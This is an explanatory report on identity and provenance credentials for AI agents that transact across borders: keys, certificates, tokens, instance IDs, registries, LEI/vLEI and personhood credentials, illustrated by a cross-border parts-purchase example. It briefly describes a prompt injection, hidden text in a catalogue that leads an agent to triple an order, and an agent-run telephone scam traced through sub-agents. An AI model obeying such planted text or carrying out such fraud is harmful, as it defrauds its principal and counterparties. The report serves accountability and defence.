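# Identity and provenance credentials for AI agents that act across borders

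## The parties behind an AI agent, and how digital credentials work

An AI agent here means AI software that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as ordering or paying, without a person approving each step. An identity credential for an agent is a digitally signed statement that others can check about the agent, the organisation that runs it or the person it acts for. A provenance record is signed information attached to content, such as a document or an image, about what produced it and how.

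Credentials matter most when an agent deals with strangers. Inside one company, staff can usually find out which software placed an order and who set it up, but a supplier on another continent cannot, because it has no contract with the agent's user and no way to inspect the software. If nobody pays for the goods, the supplier may have to pursue an unfamiliar company under foreign law.

Engineers have worked on parts of this problem for decades. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes agent identification as a recurring theme at the 127th meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, and adds that much of the discussion there was not particularly new. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project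 at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to apply existing identity standards to agents.

### Who stands behind an agent

A German company that makes machines might buy some of its parts abroad through a purchasing agent that a US company runs. The US company pays another company for access to the AI model inside the agent. The agent orders parts from a supplier in Singapore and passes the shipping to a sub-agent, a second agent that handles one piece of the task.

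The German machine maker is the principal, the person or organisation the agent acts for. It knows which parts it needs and who in the company approved the spending, and it controls the budget and the instructions. It probably knows little about which servers the agent runs on.

The US company is the operator, meaning it runs the agent and can stop it. It chooses the model, writes the agent's standing instructions, connects it to shops and payment services, and keeps the logs. It can tell which customer each running copy serves, but it may not be able to judge well whether 400 bearings is a sensible order for that customer. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls this party the deployer. It notes that one company can be both developer and deployer, that deployers can form chains (one company runs a system for a second, which modifies it and offers it to a third), and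 that some users run systems for themselves. In that last case, the principal and the operator are the same.

The developer trained the model, has the test results, and controls new versions. If it also hosts the model, it can cut off the operator's access. It has no particular reason to know that a supplier in Singapore exists.

An instance is one running copy of the agent, with its own user, instructions and history. The operator may run thousands at once for different customers. Chan and colleagues single out the instance because two copies of the same system can behave differently if their users give them different instructions, an attacker hijacks one, or one malfunctions. Designers of an identifier have to choose whether it names the instance, the agent or the company.

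The supplier is the counterparty, meaning the person, service or agent that deals with the AI agent and must decide whether to rely on its credentials. It has the least information of any party, because it sees only the messages that arrive and any credentials attached to them. It controls only its own side of the deal, where it can ship, refuse, or ask for payment in advance.

### Keys, signatures and certificates

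Digital credentials depend on pairs of numbers called keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. NIST's *Glossary* to its digital identity guidelines defines a digital signature as an operation in which the private key signs data and the public key verifies the signature.

A toy version of RSA, a long-established signature scheme, shows how one number can check the work of another without revealing it. Let the public key be the pair (33, 3) and the private key be 7. To sign the message 2, the owner raises it to the seventh power and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33:

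2⁷ = 128 = 3 × 33 + 29, so the signature is 29.

Anyone can check this by raising the signature to the third power and again keeping the remainder:

29³ = 24,389 = 739 × 33 + 2, which gives back the message, 2.

If someone alters the message to 5, the check fails. With numbers this small, a forger can factor 33 into 3 and 11 and work out the private key. Real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, too large for anyone to factor in practice. Real systems also sign a hash of the message, a short fingerprint of fixed length, because finding two different messages with the same hash is computationally infeasible.

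A valid signature shows that the data came from someone with the private key and that nobody has changed it since. It also makes it hard for the signer to deny the message later, which engineers call non-repudiation. NIST points out that a signature does not hide the message or prevent replay. A thief who copies a signed order for 50 pumps can send it again, and the signature will still be valid. Systems guard against this by adding a nonce, a value that the sender never uses twice with the same key.

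So far the supplier knows only that some key signed the order. A certificate ties the key to a name. It is a statement, signed by a certificate authority (an organisation that vouches for identities), that a given public key belongs to a given company or website. The supplier then has to decide whether to believe the certificate authority, whose own key may depend on a certificate from another authority. The chain ends at a trust anchor, an issuer or public key that the supplier accepts without needing another certificate. Web browsers come with a list of trust anchors, but there is no such common list for agents that cross from one organisation to another. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) observe in *AI Identity* that the receiving service typically has no prior basis for trusting whoever issued the agent's identity.

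An access token is data that a service accepts as evidence of permission. OAuth, the most common standard for issuing tokens, lets a person allow an app to read their calendar without handing over the password. Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has them. A proof-of-possession token works only together with a private key. The sender uses that key to sign fresh details for each request, such as the address, the time and a nonce, so a thief who has only the token cannot use it. Token theft is common enough that in September NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting tokens.

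Verifiable credentials are a more general format from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the main standards body for the web. *Verifiable Credentials Overview v1.0* (Bernstein, Burnett and colleagues, 2026) describes three roles: an issuer makes and signs a set of claims about a subject, a holder keeps the credential and presents it, and a verifier checks it. In its example, a university certifies that Pat is one of its alumni. Pat stores the credential and later shows it to an employer, whose software checks the signature and the dates. The holder can also present only some of the claims. In a purchase, the machine maker could issue a credential about what its agent may buy, the agent would hold it, and the supplier would verify it.

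W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024) warns that the verifiability of a credential does not imply that its claims are true. If a careless issuer certifies a shell company as a reputable manufacturer, every signature will still be valid. The supplier can therefore be only as confident in the claims as the issuer's checks warrant.

### Three separate questions

A counterparty that meets an unfamiliar agent needs to know who it is, what it may do and who is answerable for it. Authentication establishes the agent's identity, which for software usually means proving control of a private key that a certificate or register ties to a name. Authorisation establishes whether a particular action falls within what the principal allowed. Attribution links an action, often weeks afterwards, to a person or organisation. A credential can help with attribution by naming an operator of record,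 the operator that others should contact and hold answerable. The law determines whether that operator or the principal owes anything.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Suppose the purchasing agent proves that it runs on the US operator's systems, then orders a 45,000-euro lathe that nobody at the machine maker wanted. Authentication succeeded even though the agent had no authority to place the order. A bearer token has the opposite defect, because it can carry valid permission to spend 500 euros without identifying who is using it.

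Agents widen the gap between the first two questions, because their behaviour can change after the check. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants text in a web page or message that the model treats as an instruction. A line hidden in a parts catalogue could lead the agent to triple its order while its keys and tokens remained valid. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that every current mechanism authenticates the container (a token, a certificate) but does not establish what the agent inside will do next.

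Answering the questions too fully can also reveal too much about the people behind an agent. Flanagan asks why anyone wants to identify agents, and what this means for the people they act for. The supplier needs to know that the machine maker will pay, but not the name, working hours or purchasing history of the employee who set up the agent.

### Why the usual identifiers fall short

The quickest way to give an agent access to a service is to give it a person's password. In NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post of 27 August 2026, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo report that this has quickly become common with both personal and company logins, and they argue that it destroys accountability. If a buyer at the machine maker shares her login for the supplier's web shop, the supplier's records will show the agent's orders as hers, because the supplier has authenticated her, not the agent. The agent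 can do whatever her account allows, such as changing the delivery address, and any later inquiry will start with her, even if the agent acted while she was asleep. Fisher and Galluzzo see the same problem when people run an agent on their own computer under their own user account, because the agent can impersonate them there too.

A separate account for the agent is a limited improvement. Chan and colleagues note that user accounts separate the activities only of AI systems that belong to different users. If the machine maker runs five instances under one account, the supplier cannot tell which one went wrong.

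API keys are long strings that a program sends with its requests, much like a password for software. Any person or program with a copy can use one, so, as NIST stresses, an API key does not prove identity. A key also tends to give access to everything the service offers, and people leave keys in configuration files and logs. A freight company would not recognise a key that the supplier issued for its own shop. API keys are still popular. According to industry figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys, and only 21.9% treat agents as identities in their own right.

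An IP address, the number that routes traffic to a device or network, is even less useful for identifying the parties. Many customers of a cloud provider may share one address, and an agent's address can change from one hour to the next. In the example, the address would probably lead to a data centre that has no connection to Germany. An investigator with legal powers might identify the operator from the cloud provider's records, but the supplier cannot do so before shipping.

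Website certificates look more promising. They let a browser confirm that it has reached a bank's real site, and Chan and colleagues use them as one of their models for agent IDs. But they normally identify the website to the visitor, and an agent shopping online is the visitor. The underlying protocol, TLS, also lets visitors present certificates, but these authenticate a connection and contain no spending limit. Otsuka and colleagues add that a request often passes through several systems, and that the later ones cannot see the original caller. A carrier contacted by the freight sub-agent would be in that position.

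One could instead ask a person to confirm every purchase. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that people who receive too many such requests begin to click "allow" by reflex, so their approval proves very little about what they intended. They recommend that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, with a firm link to the user or system that operates it. They think existing standards such as OAuth provide the foundation. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series in October.

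Otsuka and colleagues disagree, arguing that extending systems built for humans will not work and that designers must start from first principles. The dispute is narrower than it sounds, since their own review rates one family of software credentials as ready for production and finds that OAuth handles a single step of delegation well. But they find no standard way to trace authority through several agents and across organisations. This gap matters much more to the supplier in Singapore than to a company whose agents stay on its own network. NIST's project will not help the supplier soon, because Booth and colleagues left external agents from untrusted sources out of the first phase.

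### Before the first order

The machine maker limits the agent to 20,000 euros per order, 60,000 euros per month, and 30 days of authority. A credential that records such limits is called a mandate. Before the first order goes through, each party needs to establish something different.

| Party | Question that matters most | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier in Singapore | All three | Whether the agent really belongs to the US operator, whether the order is within the limits, and which company will pay or take the complaint |
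| German machine maker | Authorisation | Whether anything will actually stop the agent at 20,000 euros, and whether the seller is the real supplier |
| US operator | Authentication | Whether the customer who sets the limits is the machine maker, and whether that employee has the power to spend its money |
| Freight sub-agent and its operator | Authorisation | Whether the purchasing agent may pass on authority to book freight, and up to what price |
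| Model developer | Attribution | Which operator to contact if an instance misbehaves |

Even these simple limits can be hard for the supplier to check. If the parts cost 19,500 euros and the freight 900, the order is within the 20,000-euro limit only if freight is excluded, so the machine maker has to decide that in advance. The monthly limit of 60,000 euros is harder to check because the supplier cannot see what the agent has already bought elsewhere. After three full orders with other sellers, a fourth, in Singapore, would exceed the monthly limit, but the supplier would not know unless someone kept a running total that it could consult.

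## Choosing what an agent's identifier should name

Anyone who keeps a running total of the agent's purchases has to decide which purchases to count together. If the total covers one running copy of the agent, the operator can reset it to zero by starting another. If it covers everything the US operator's software buys, other customers' orders will use up the machine maker's 60,000 euros. The same problem arises when a supplier wants to block an agent, complain about it or look up its history, because all of these depend on what the identifier refers to.

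In a February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked industry what information an agent's identity must include and whether the identity should stay fixed or change with each task. They also asked whether to tie the identity to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries, and how to enforce that.

### Six candidates

An identifier could name the AI model. A supplier that knew the model could look up its published test results, and might take more care with one that attackers can easily hijack. But thousands of unrelated businesses may use the same model, so blocking one bad customer by its model would block all the others too. The name can also stay the same while the model changes. Chan and colleagues noted in April 2024 that OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating its system card, the document that describes a system's abilities and risks.

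A product name with a version number, such as release 4.2 of the US operator's purchasing agent, is more specific. If release 4.2 doubles orders by mistake, suppliers can refuse it until the operator fixes it. They still cannot tell one customer's copy from another's. This distinction between software and its copies came up at the Internet Engineering Task Force's November meeting, in a joint session of the working groups on OAuth and on the identity of running software. Flanagan reports that participants discussed the client identifier, the name under which a program asks for OAuth tokens. Engineers have not always been precise about whether it refers to the software or to one instance of it.

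With an instance identifier, the supplier can block or report a single copy of an agent and leave the rest alone. But an instance may run for only a minute or two. By the time a wrong shipment reaches Hamburg, the instance that ordered it has stopped running, and its identifier helps only if the operator kept records under it. A new instance also has no history, so an operator can escape a bad reputation by restarting the agent.

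Machine identifiers are harder to fake, because many computers contain a security chip with a secret key that nobody can copy out. They suit a delivery robot, which stays in one body, much better than cloud software, where one machine may run many customers' agents and one agent may move between machines several times a day. A machine's identifier also stays the same if the operator replaces all the software on it.

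Domain names, the readable part of a web address, can be checked with existing tools. A supplier's software can look up the name and use a certificate to confirm that the other side controls it, and the name stays the same when the agent is updated or restarted. However, if a company forgets to renew its domain, a stranger can buy it and inherit the reputation of every agent named under it. Controlling a domain also does not prove which company is legally behind it.

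The last option is to name only the party in control, either the operator or the principal, and not the software. Companies usually outlast software versions, and the supplier can invoice or sue a company. But if one of the operator's thousand instances starts sending nonsense orders, the supplier can't single it out and must either block the operator altogether or put up with the orders.

### The 2024 proposal for instance IDs

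The idea of giving each instance its own ID goes back to the 2024 paper by Chan and colleagues. They compared the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one plane and leads to its maintenance and incident history, but can also lead to information about every plane of that type. They define an instance as having one initial user and one context window, the text that the model is working from. For most purposes, this means a single chat session.

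The proposed ID contains an identifier and attributes. The identifier is a unique string, which in the simplest version combines a code for the system with a code for the instance. The attributes are any other information that might help someone decide how to deal with the instance. They can describe its behaviour (past incidents), its properties (test results, a system card), its context (standing instructions, memory) or its relationships to other instances. The same kind of attribute can be narrow or broad. For example, an ID might link to incidents involving this instance, this user, or every hospital that used a given version of the system.

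For a first trial, Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest only a system card, a database of incidents with the system, and the IDs of ancestor and descendant instances. They treat user identification as suitable only for high-stakes settings.

The paper also distinguishes between two groups of readers. Primary parties, such as the supplier, receive the ID when they deal with the instance, while secondary parties, such as auditors and regulators, get it from a primary party or from records. The two groups need not see the same attributes. For example, only a government authority might see who the user is. Standing instructions are a harder case because they may contain private details as well as a jailbreak (text designed to defeat the model's safeguards), which the supplier would want to know about. The paper leaves open how long an ID should stay available after its instance stops, and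 compares this to the fixed periods for which banks must keep records.

The links between instances matter when one agent starts others. In one of the paper's scenarios, a user sets up an agent to run a telephone scam, and the agent creates sub-agents through several different companies. The telephone service stores each sub-agent's ID with its calls. When victims complain, investigators follow the links from the sub-agents back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police might be able to do the same by tracing IP addresses, in which case the IDs would only save time. The scenario also works only if the scammer uses companies that issue IDs or the telephone service refuses callers without them.

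Software is easy to copy and change, so the operator needs rules for when to issue a new ID. If a user reloads a saved session, the paper tentatively advises keeping the old ID, because the earlier history still helps to explain the behaviour. If a user goes back to an earlier point and continues in two directions, each branch gets its own ID and a link to their common ancestor. A fine-tuned (further trained) system gets a new system code that links to the old one. These rules are easy to evade. For example, a user can paste the contents of an old session into a new one, and the operator would have to compare users' inputs to notice.

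Chan and colleagues then give four conditions that must hold before a counterparty can trust an ID, and an attack on each of the first three:

- The ID that arrives is the one its author created. In tampering, an attacker changes it on the way, for instance by replacing the address for complaints.
- The author is who the ID says it is. In ID spoofing, an attacker writes a new ID and attributes it to the US operator.
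- The ID belongs to the instance that presents it. In instance spoofing, an attacker takes a genuine ID and uses it for another agent.
- The counterparty trusts the author.

Encrypted connections like those used for web traffic protect against tampering, and the operator's digital signature protects against ID spoofing. Instance spoofing requires a further safeguard, because a stolen ID still has its valid signature. The paper suggests binding the ID to each output with existing content provenance methods. For orders, the operator could put a public key in the ID and have the instance sign each order with the matching private key, much as with a proof-of-possession token.

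The paper sets aside the fourth condition and the accuracy of the attributes, although both matter a great deal to a supplier abroad. Misplaced confidence in IDs could also hurt innocent parties. If an attacker's agent impersonates the machine maker's, the machine maker may have to prove a flaw in the ID system to clear its name. Chan and colleagues therefore advise investigators not to rely on IDs alone.

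They recommend only limited experiments, mainly where agents make financial transactions or contact people. They would let services slow down agents that have no ID but not shut them out, because shutting them out might deny access to people who run agents on their own computers, with no company to issue an ID. They suggest that an automated issuer could eventually help these users, as Let's Encrypt helped websites by automating certificates.

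### From one ID to several

In a later paper, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan and other co-authors treat agent IDs separately from identity binding, which connects an agent or its actions to a legal identity, such as a company's.

Public bodies have since taken an interest. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, an international statement on AI safety, includes a principle on traceable identity. In August, Doug Cossa said that the US government did not yet have a unified system across its agencies for establishing AI agents' identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). NIST's concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, as Galluzzo (2026) notes in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, and NIST now plans to carry out the project the paper proposed. Booth and three co-authors published design tenets for agent identity systems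 in October.

Several companies that sell identity products tend, in their comments to NIST, to split the identifier into layers. SpruceID proposes a lasting identity that belongs to an organisation and reflects the agent's hardware, software and ownership. Permissions would be separate and short-lived, issued for one task at a time. An auditor could then follow the same agent for a year even if its permissions changed every hour.

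GrokingClaw's *NIST NCCoE Public Comment* describes three layers of identity. The developer signs an identity for the software that lists what it can do. Each deployment then gets an instance identity that includes its owner, permissions and expiry date. A session identity covers a single task and records who delegated it. GrokingClaw therefore uses "instance" to mean a deployment that may handle many tasks, while Chan and colleagues use it to mean something closer to a single conversation. A supplier that blocks an instance needs to know which of these it is blocking.

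Persona (2026), which sells identity checks, argues that the delegation chain must start with a verified sponsor, either a person or an organisation, because everything after that depends on this first check. The argument is sound, though Persona has a commercial interest in making it. If nobody has checked that the machine maker's account belongs to the machine maker, even a perfect record of what the agent did could lead to the wrong company. SpruceID agrees at least that an agent's delegation chain should lead back to a responsible legal person.

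NIST found in August that businesses and identity vendors broadly agreed on giving agents their own identifiers, but it expected more difficulty with consumers' agents. A shop has little or no control over the identity of a customer's agent. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for logging in without passwords, is in the early stages of looking at ways to give agents credentials bound to their users' identities. Agents that run on people's own computers are also hard to list in any central register.

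### A registry entry or a known controller

The most ambitious proposal for giving agents their own identity is *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force. It would give each agent, including robots, a permanent entry in a registry. Drake argues that existing systems assume a person or a human organisation is behind every identity, and that this assumption is becoming obsolete.

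The registry is modelled on the domain name system. A governing body sets the rules, registry operators keep the databases, and competing registrars sign up the agents. To enrol at the higher levels of trust, an agent must prove that it has access to a security chip, smart card or similar component whose key the manufacturer has certified. The registry stores a hash of the component's public key and checks that nobody has already registered it. This makes Sybil attacks, in which one party pretends to be many, more expensive because each identity at these levels requires a separate device.

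In Drake's design, nobody can revoke or reassign an identity, and its reputation stays with it permanently. A registrar can cancel the link to a lost or compromised device, and counterparties can stop trusting a particular issuer, but the identity remains. The identifier contains no country, role or level of trust, because these can change and agents work across borders. Separate signed claims supply these details. Agents without suitable hardware can join at a lower level and build a reputation. An agent does not need a human operator.

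The May version of the draft expired on 24 November 2026. Its hardware requirement would make it expensive to flood a free service with fake agents, but it would protect the supplier in Singapore much less, because a fraudster hoping to steal 20,000 euros' worth of bearings can easily afford one new device. The same chip also doesn't guarantee the same agent, since the operator could replace the model and all its instructions and keep the good reputation. For a sale on credit, an agent with no operator is close to useless, because the supplier would have nobody to invoice.

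The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), which oversees a worldwide system of identifiers for companies, argues that knowing who controls an agent may be enough for now. Flanagan raises a similar doubt on privacy grounds. People want to identify agents to settle liability, improve service, keep out attackers or protect their business models, and she points out that these aims require different information. Some may not require identifying the agent at all. A service can check that an agent has permission to do something without learning who gave that permission.

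To test both positions, suppose that a freight company runs the freight sub-agent in the cloud for 90 seconds, and that it books space on a ship for 900 euros. It probably runs in a container, an isolated software environment that Drake lists among the places without hardware security. It could therefore enrol only at the lower level, with no reputation, and the registry would keep a permanent entry for 90 seconds of work. The freight company could instead register one long-lived agent and make all its bookings under that name. But the carrier would then learn little more than it would from the company's name, and it would still need a separate claim to find out who was paying.

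If the carrier knows only that the freight company controls the sub-agent, it can send the bill to the right place, so GLEIF's position works for a booking that goes well. It works less well if the sub-agent gets stuck and books the same space 40 times. The freight company may have 3,000 sub-agents running, and the carrier cannot tell the company which one to stop. If the carrier cancels the sub-agent's access, that will not protect other carriers.

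In the approach Chan and colleagues describe, each affected service reports the same ID to the company that runs the agent, which can then see that the complaints concern a single instance and shut it down. The freight company can number its own sub-agents without a worldwide registry, because only it has to look the numbers up. It should also record which purchasing agent made the request, and the purchasing agent should sign that link. Without the signature, any sub-agent could claim to work for a respectable parent.

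A verified controller plus a number that the controller assigns would therefore meet most of the carrier's and the supplier's needs. This depends on the controller being honest and reachable. A freight company that wanted to hide a faulty sub-agent could give it a new number every minute, and a careless one could lose its logs. The case for an independent registry is stronger for agents that run for years, move between operators, and need to keep their history when they move.

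### A record for the purchasing agent

The US operator could issue the following record to the instance that buys the machine maker's parts. The names and numbers are invented.

| Field | Entry | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Operator of record | The US operator's legal name and company identifier | The supplier knows which company runs the agent |
| Principal | The machine maker's legal name and company identifier | The supplier knows who is buying |
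| Software | Purchasing agent, release 4.2 | Suppliers can refuse a release with a known fault |
| Model | The developer's name and the exact model version | The supplier can look up test results, and an investigator can find the developer |
| Instance | 7f3a91, a random string that the operator never reuses | The supplier can block or report this copy alone |
| Parent | None | The freight sub-agent's record would name instance 7f3a91 here |
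| Public key | A key that belongs to this instance only | The supplier can check the signature on each order, so a stolen record is useless without the private key |
| Mandate | Number M-2081, with a link to the limits | Purchases by every instance under this mandate count towards the same 60,000 euros |
| Configuration | A link to an attestation, signed evidence of which software is running | The supplier can check the software and model entries |
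| Urgent contact | A staffed telephone number and email address | Anyone can ask the operator to stop the instance |
| Validity | 08:00 on 7 December to 08:00 on 8 December 2026 | A thief who steals the private key has at most a day to use it |
| Signature | The US operator's signature over all the other fields | The supplier can detect changes and forgeries |

If the operator moves to release 4.3 overnight, it issues a new record with a new instance string and a new key. The operator, principal and mandate entries stay the same, so the update does not reset the monthly total. The supplier should keep the old record, since a complaint about bearings that arrive in January will concern an instance that stopped running in December.

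Some counterparties should get a shorter version of the record. A shop that only answers a price enquiry doesn't need the machine maker's name. The supplier does need it before shipping on credit, and also needs better evidence than this record, because both company names in it are the US operator's own statements.

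## Proving who the principal and the operator are in another country

A fraudster posing as an operator could put the name of any respectable German manufacturer into an agent's record, sign it, and order 19,500 euros of bearings for delivery to a rented warehouse. The supplier needs someone independent to confirm that the manufacturer and the operator exist, that the people using their names represent them, and that the signing keys are theirs.

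Company registers can confirm that a company exists. Germany's commercial register also lists a company's managing directors and anyone with Prokura, a broad power to act for the business. The United States has no national register. Each state keeps its own, and Delaware's free online search does not show a company's officers. A supplier with customers in 40 countries would have to learn dozens of registers. Impostors can read public registers too, so knowing a company's details does not prove that an order came from that company.

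### A common number for companies

The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a code of 20 letters and digits that identifies one company or other organisation anywhere in the world. Financial regulators created it after struggling, during the 2008 crisis, to work out which firms owed each other money. The Global LEI Foundation (GLEIF) runs the system under a committee of public authorities from more than 50 jurisdictions, according to GLEIF's working paper *Agentic AI in Payments* (Griffin, McKenna and colleagues, 2026).

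To get an LEI, the machine maker gives its name, address and registration number to an LEI issuer, a business that GLEIF has accredited. The issuer compares these details with the German commercial register and publishes a record that anyone can search for free. The issuer should repeat the check every year when the maker renews its LEI.

The last two characters of the code guard against typing errors. GLEIF's own LEI is 506700GE1G29325QX363. Replacing each letter with a number (A is 10, B is 11 and so on up to Z, which is 35) gives

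5067001614116293252633363,

which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. Every valid LEI does, and almost any typing error changes the remainder. The supplier's software can run this test without going online, but it catches only mistakes, because a fraudster can copy a valid code.

GLEIF's *Global LEI System Business Report* (2026) counts more than 3.1 million active LEIs at the end of June, including about 236,000 in Germany and 335,000 in the United States. Most small companies in both countries have none. Public sources fully confirm the name and address in 87.9% of records, but ownership is much less well documented. About 89% of organisations report no direct parent under the system's accounting definition, and where a parent has an LEI, 42.6% of the reported links are supported only by the organisation's own statement.

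Many companies also stop renewing their LEIs. The overall renewal rate was 57.1% in the second quarter, and 74.4% in Germany. LEI Worldwide, which sells LEIs, calculates from GLEIF's April figures that 60% of operating US entities' LEIs had lapsed, against 22% in Germany. It suspects that US providers compete to issue LEIs and neglect renewals, but GLEIF ranks the United States among its five least competitive markets, so competition can hardly be the whole explanation. LEI Worldwide's example of India is more convincing, because the central bank there ties LEIs to banking obligations and only 15% of Indian LEIs have lapsed.

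A company with a lapsed LEI may be healthy, but nobody has rechecked its details in the past year. The supplier can challenge the record if it finds an error. About 80% of the challenges in August 2026 led to changes, and closing one took five days on average, according to GLEIF's *Global LEI Data Quality Report* (2026). Users presumably challenge records that already look wrong, so the 80% figure is weak evidence about the accuracy of the rest.

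### A signed version of the number

The verifiable LEI, or vLEI, is a digital credential that ties a company's LEI to keys that the company controls. GLEIF's *verifiable LEI (vLEI) Ecosystem Governance Framework v3.0 Primary Document* (2023) makes qualified vLEI issuers responsible for issuing it. These are separate from ordinary LEI issuers, although one corporate group may run both. For example, NordLEI's *Global vLEI requalified as QVI under new identity* describes a sister company as the first qualified issuer established in Europe.

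GLEIF's *Legal Entity vLEI Credential Framework* (2026) sets out the procedure. For the machine maker, it would run roughly as follows:

1. Someone with authority to sign for the machine maker approaches a qualified issuer. Before the two sign a contract, the issuer checks that person's identity and signing authority.
2. This person appoints the representatives who will control the company's credential. There should be at least three if the company has enough suitable staff. If there are two or more, at least two must sign before the company can use the credential.
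3. The issuer, or a contractor, checks each representative's identity. It can follow NIST's rules for identity checks or accept a national digital identity, such as Singapore's SingPass or one of the stronger EU schemes.
4. The representatives join a live video meeting with the issuer. Its employee compares them with their identity documents and sends a challenge, a message made for that meeting alone. Each representative signs it with a private key, and the employee checks the signatures on the spot.
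5. One employee of the issuer creates and signs the credential, and a second approves and signs it. The representatives then sign to accept it, and GLEIF lists it on the company's public LEI page.

The signed challenge is the most important part for a foreign supplier. An old signature would not work, so a correct answer shows that the people in the meeting control the keys at that moment. GLEIF added a ban on video filters and avatars to the rules in April 2024, but the issuer's employee still has to notice a deepfake.

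When the supplier later receives a vLEI, its software follows the signatures from the machine maker's credential to the issuer's, and from there to GLEIF, the trust anchor. A supplier that accepts GLEIF can check companies from any country in the same way, without knowing their issuers. The issuer's own credential allows it to issue, verify and revoke vLEIs, as GLEIF's *Qualified vLEI Issuer Identifier Governance Framework and vLEI Credential Framework* (2026) explains.

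This dependence on one organisation creates a risk for the machine maker. If GLEIF revokes an issuer's credential, every vLEI from that issuer becomes invalid after 90 days, so the machine maker could lose its credential through no fault of its own.

GLEIF acknowledges that a vLEI does not certify that a company is honest, complies with the law or is safe to do business with, so a company about to go bankrupt can have a valid one.

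### An officer's role

The supplier may also want to know who inside the machine maker approved the agent. GLEIF has a separate credential for official roles, such as managing director or chief financial officer. GLEIF's *Legal Entity Official Organizational Role vLEI Credential Framework* (2026) requires both the company and the issuer to confirm the role.

The company's representatives first check that the officer controls the key, and may skip the other identity checks for a colleague they know well. They then send the issuer a signed authorisation with the officer's name and role. The issuer looks for the officer in an official public source, such as a business register. If it finds nothing, it can accept notarised articles of association, board minutes or a certificate of incumbency (a formal statement of who holds which office). It must reject uncertified papers and documents it can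 find only through the company's own links.

The issuer also checks that the company's LEI is up to date. A US company with a lapsed LEI would have to renew it before an officer could get this credential. After this check, the officer has to join a live meeting with the issuer and answer another challenge.

At the machine maker, the managing directors would pass the register check easily. The head of purchasing would probably not appear in the register unless she had Prokura. The company could instead give her a credential for a role it defines itself, which GLEIF calls an engagement context role. This may suit the supplier well, because the supplier mainly needs the company's own statement that she may buy parts, and no public register contains that.

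In a company with only one employee, the same person may approve the contract, control the company's credential and hold the official role. One signature is then enough. A one-person US operator could therefore have the same type of credential as a large bank, but would have no colleague to catch a mistake or refuse to join a fraud.

The system also reduces officers' privacy, because they must agree to let GLEIF publish their names and roles. If an officer leaves the post or withdraws consent, the company must revoke the credential and GLEIF removes the details from its site. Until the company revokes it, a former finance director could still present a credential that looks valid. Griffin and colleagues propose adding a credential for the agent below the officer's, but this is still a design.

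### People without a company

A hobbyist at home who buys motor parts through an agent has no company to vouch for the agent. In the EU, the most obvious proof of identity will be the new digital identity wallet, a phone app that holds official identity data and other credentials. The revised eIDAS regulation, the EU law on electronic identification and trust services, requires member states to offer one by late December 2026.

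Using the wallet is voluntary, and the holder chooses what to show. The hobbyist could prove that she is over 18 without giving her date of birth, or use a pseudonym where the law does not require her real name. She could also use the wallet to sign a statement that a particular agent works for her, without having to give the agent the wallet.

The supplier in Singapore may have trouble using the wallets. A business that wants to rely on them has to register in the member state where it is established, and a company with no establishment in the EU has no obvious place to register. The supplier might still benefit from a signed document, but it could not simply connect its web shop to the wallets as a German shop could.

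Some services need to know only that an agent is acting for a real person. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed personhood credentials for such services in 2024. An issuer gives each eligible person at most one credential, which the holder can use to prove that they are a person without revealing who they are. The holder has a different pseudonym for each service, so services cannot track the holder by comparing records.

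A toy example shows how one secret can produce several pseudonyms. Let the hobbyist's secret be 6, and give each website its own public number. Her wallet raises the website's number to the sixth power and keeps the remainder after dividing by 23:

Website A, number 5: 5⁶ = 15,625 = 679 × 23 + 8, so her pseudonym is 8.

Website B, number 7: 7⁶ = 117,649 = 5,115 × 23 + 4, so her pseudonym is 4.

A user's wallet derives a different pseudonym for each website from one secret, such as 8 at website A and 4 at website B. Her pseudonym at website A is always 8, so the website can limit her to three agents or block her if they misbehave. With large enough numbers, the two websites cannot tell that the pseudonyms come from the same secret. The wallet adds a zero-knowledge proof, which shows a website that an issuer approved the secret without revealing the secret itself. The issuer can approve the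 secret without seeing it, so it cannot work out the pseudonyms either.

Like Drake's registry, this would protect a free service from fake accounts much better than it would protect a supplier selling on credit, which cannot invoice a pseudonym. People may also sell or lend their credentials, and a scammer could pay 500 people for theirs. The issuer also has to decide who is eligible, and people without official papers could lose access to services that now accept anyone.

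### Who keeps the operator's name

The supplier also needs to know whom to contact when an agent goes wrong. The ways to make the name of an operator of record available differ mainly in who holds the name and when the supplier can see it.

A public register would be the simplest option for the supplier, which could look up the US operator before accepting an order and find a legal name, an address and an urgent contact. Companies would lose little privacy, since many of these details are already public, but an individual who runs an agent at home would lose much more. Domain name owners had the same problem. Until 2018, anyone could look up the names and addresses of many of them. After the EU's data protection law took effect that year, registrars hid most personal details and released them only on request.

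Another option is a certificate from an accredited issuer, such as a vLEI. The issuer checks the operator once, and the operator shows the certificate only to the parties it deals with. However, the operator pays the issuer and chooses which one to use, so a dishonest operator will look for the laxest. Suppose that the supplier accepts 20 issuers, and that each has a 2% chance of wrongly approving a certain shell company. If their mistakes are independent, a fraudster who applies to all of them succeeds with a probability of

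1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33.

The risk has risen from one in fifty to one in three. If one issuer hardly checks, the fraudster can go to that one. Website security has the same weakness. In 2011, attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and obtained a false certificate for Google's sites. Browsers accepted it until their makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities.

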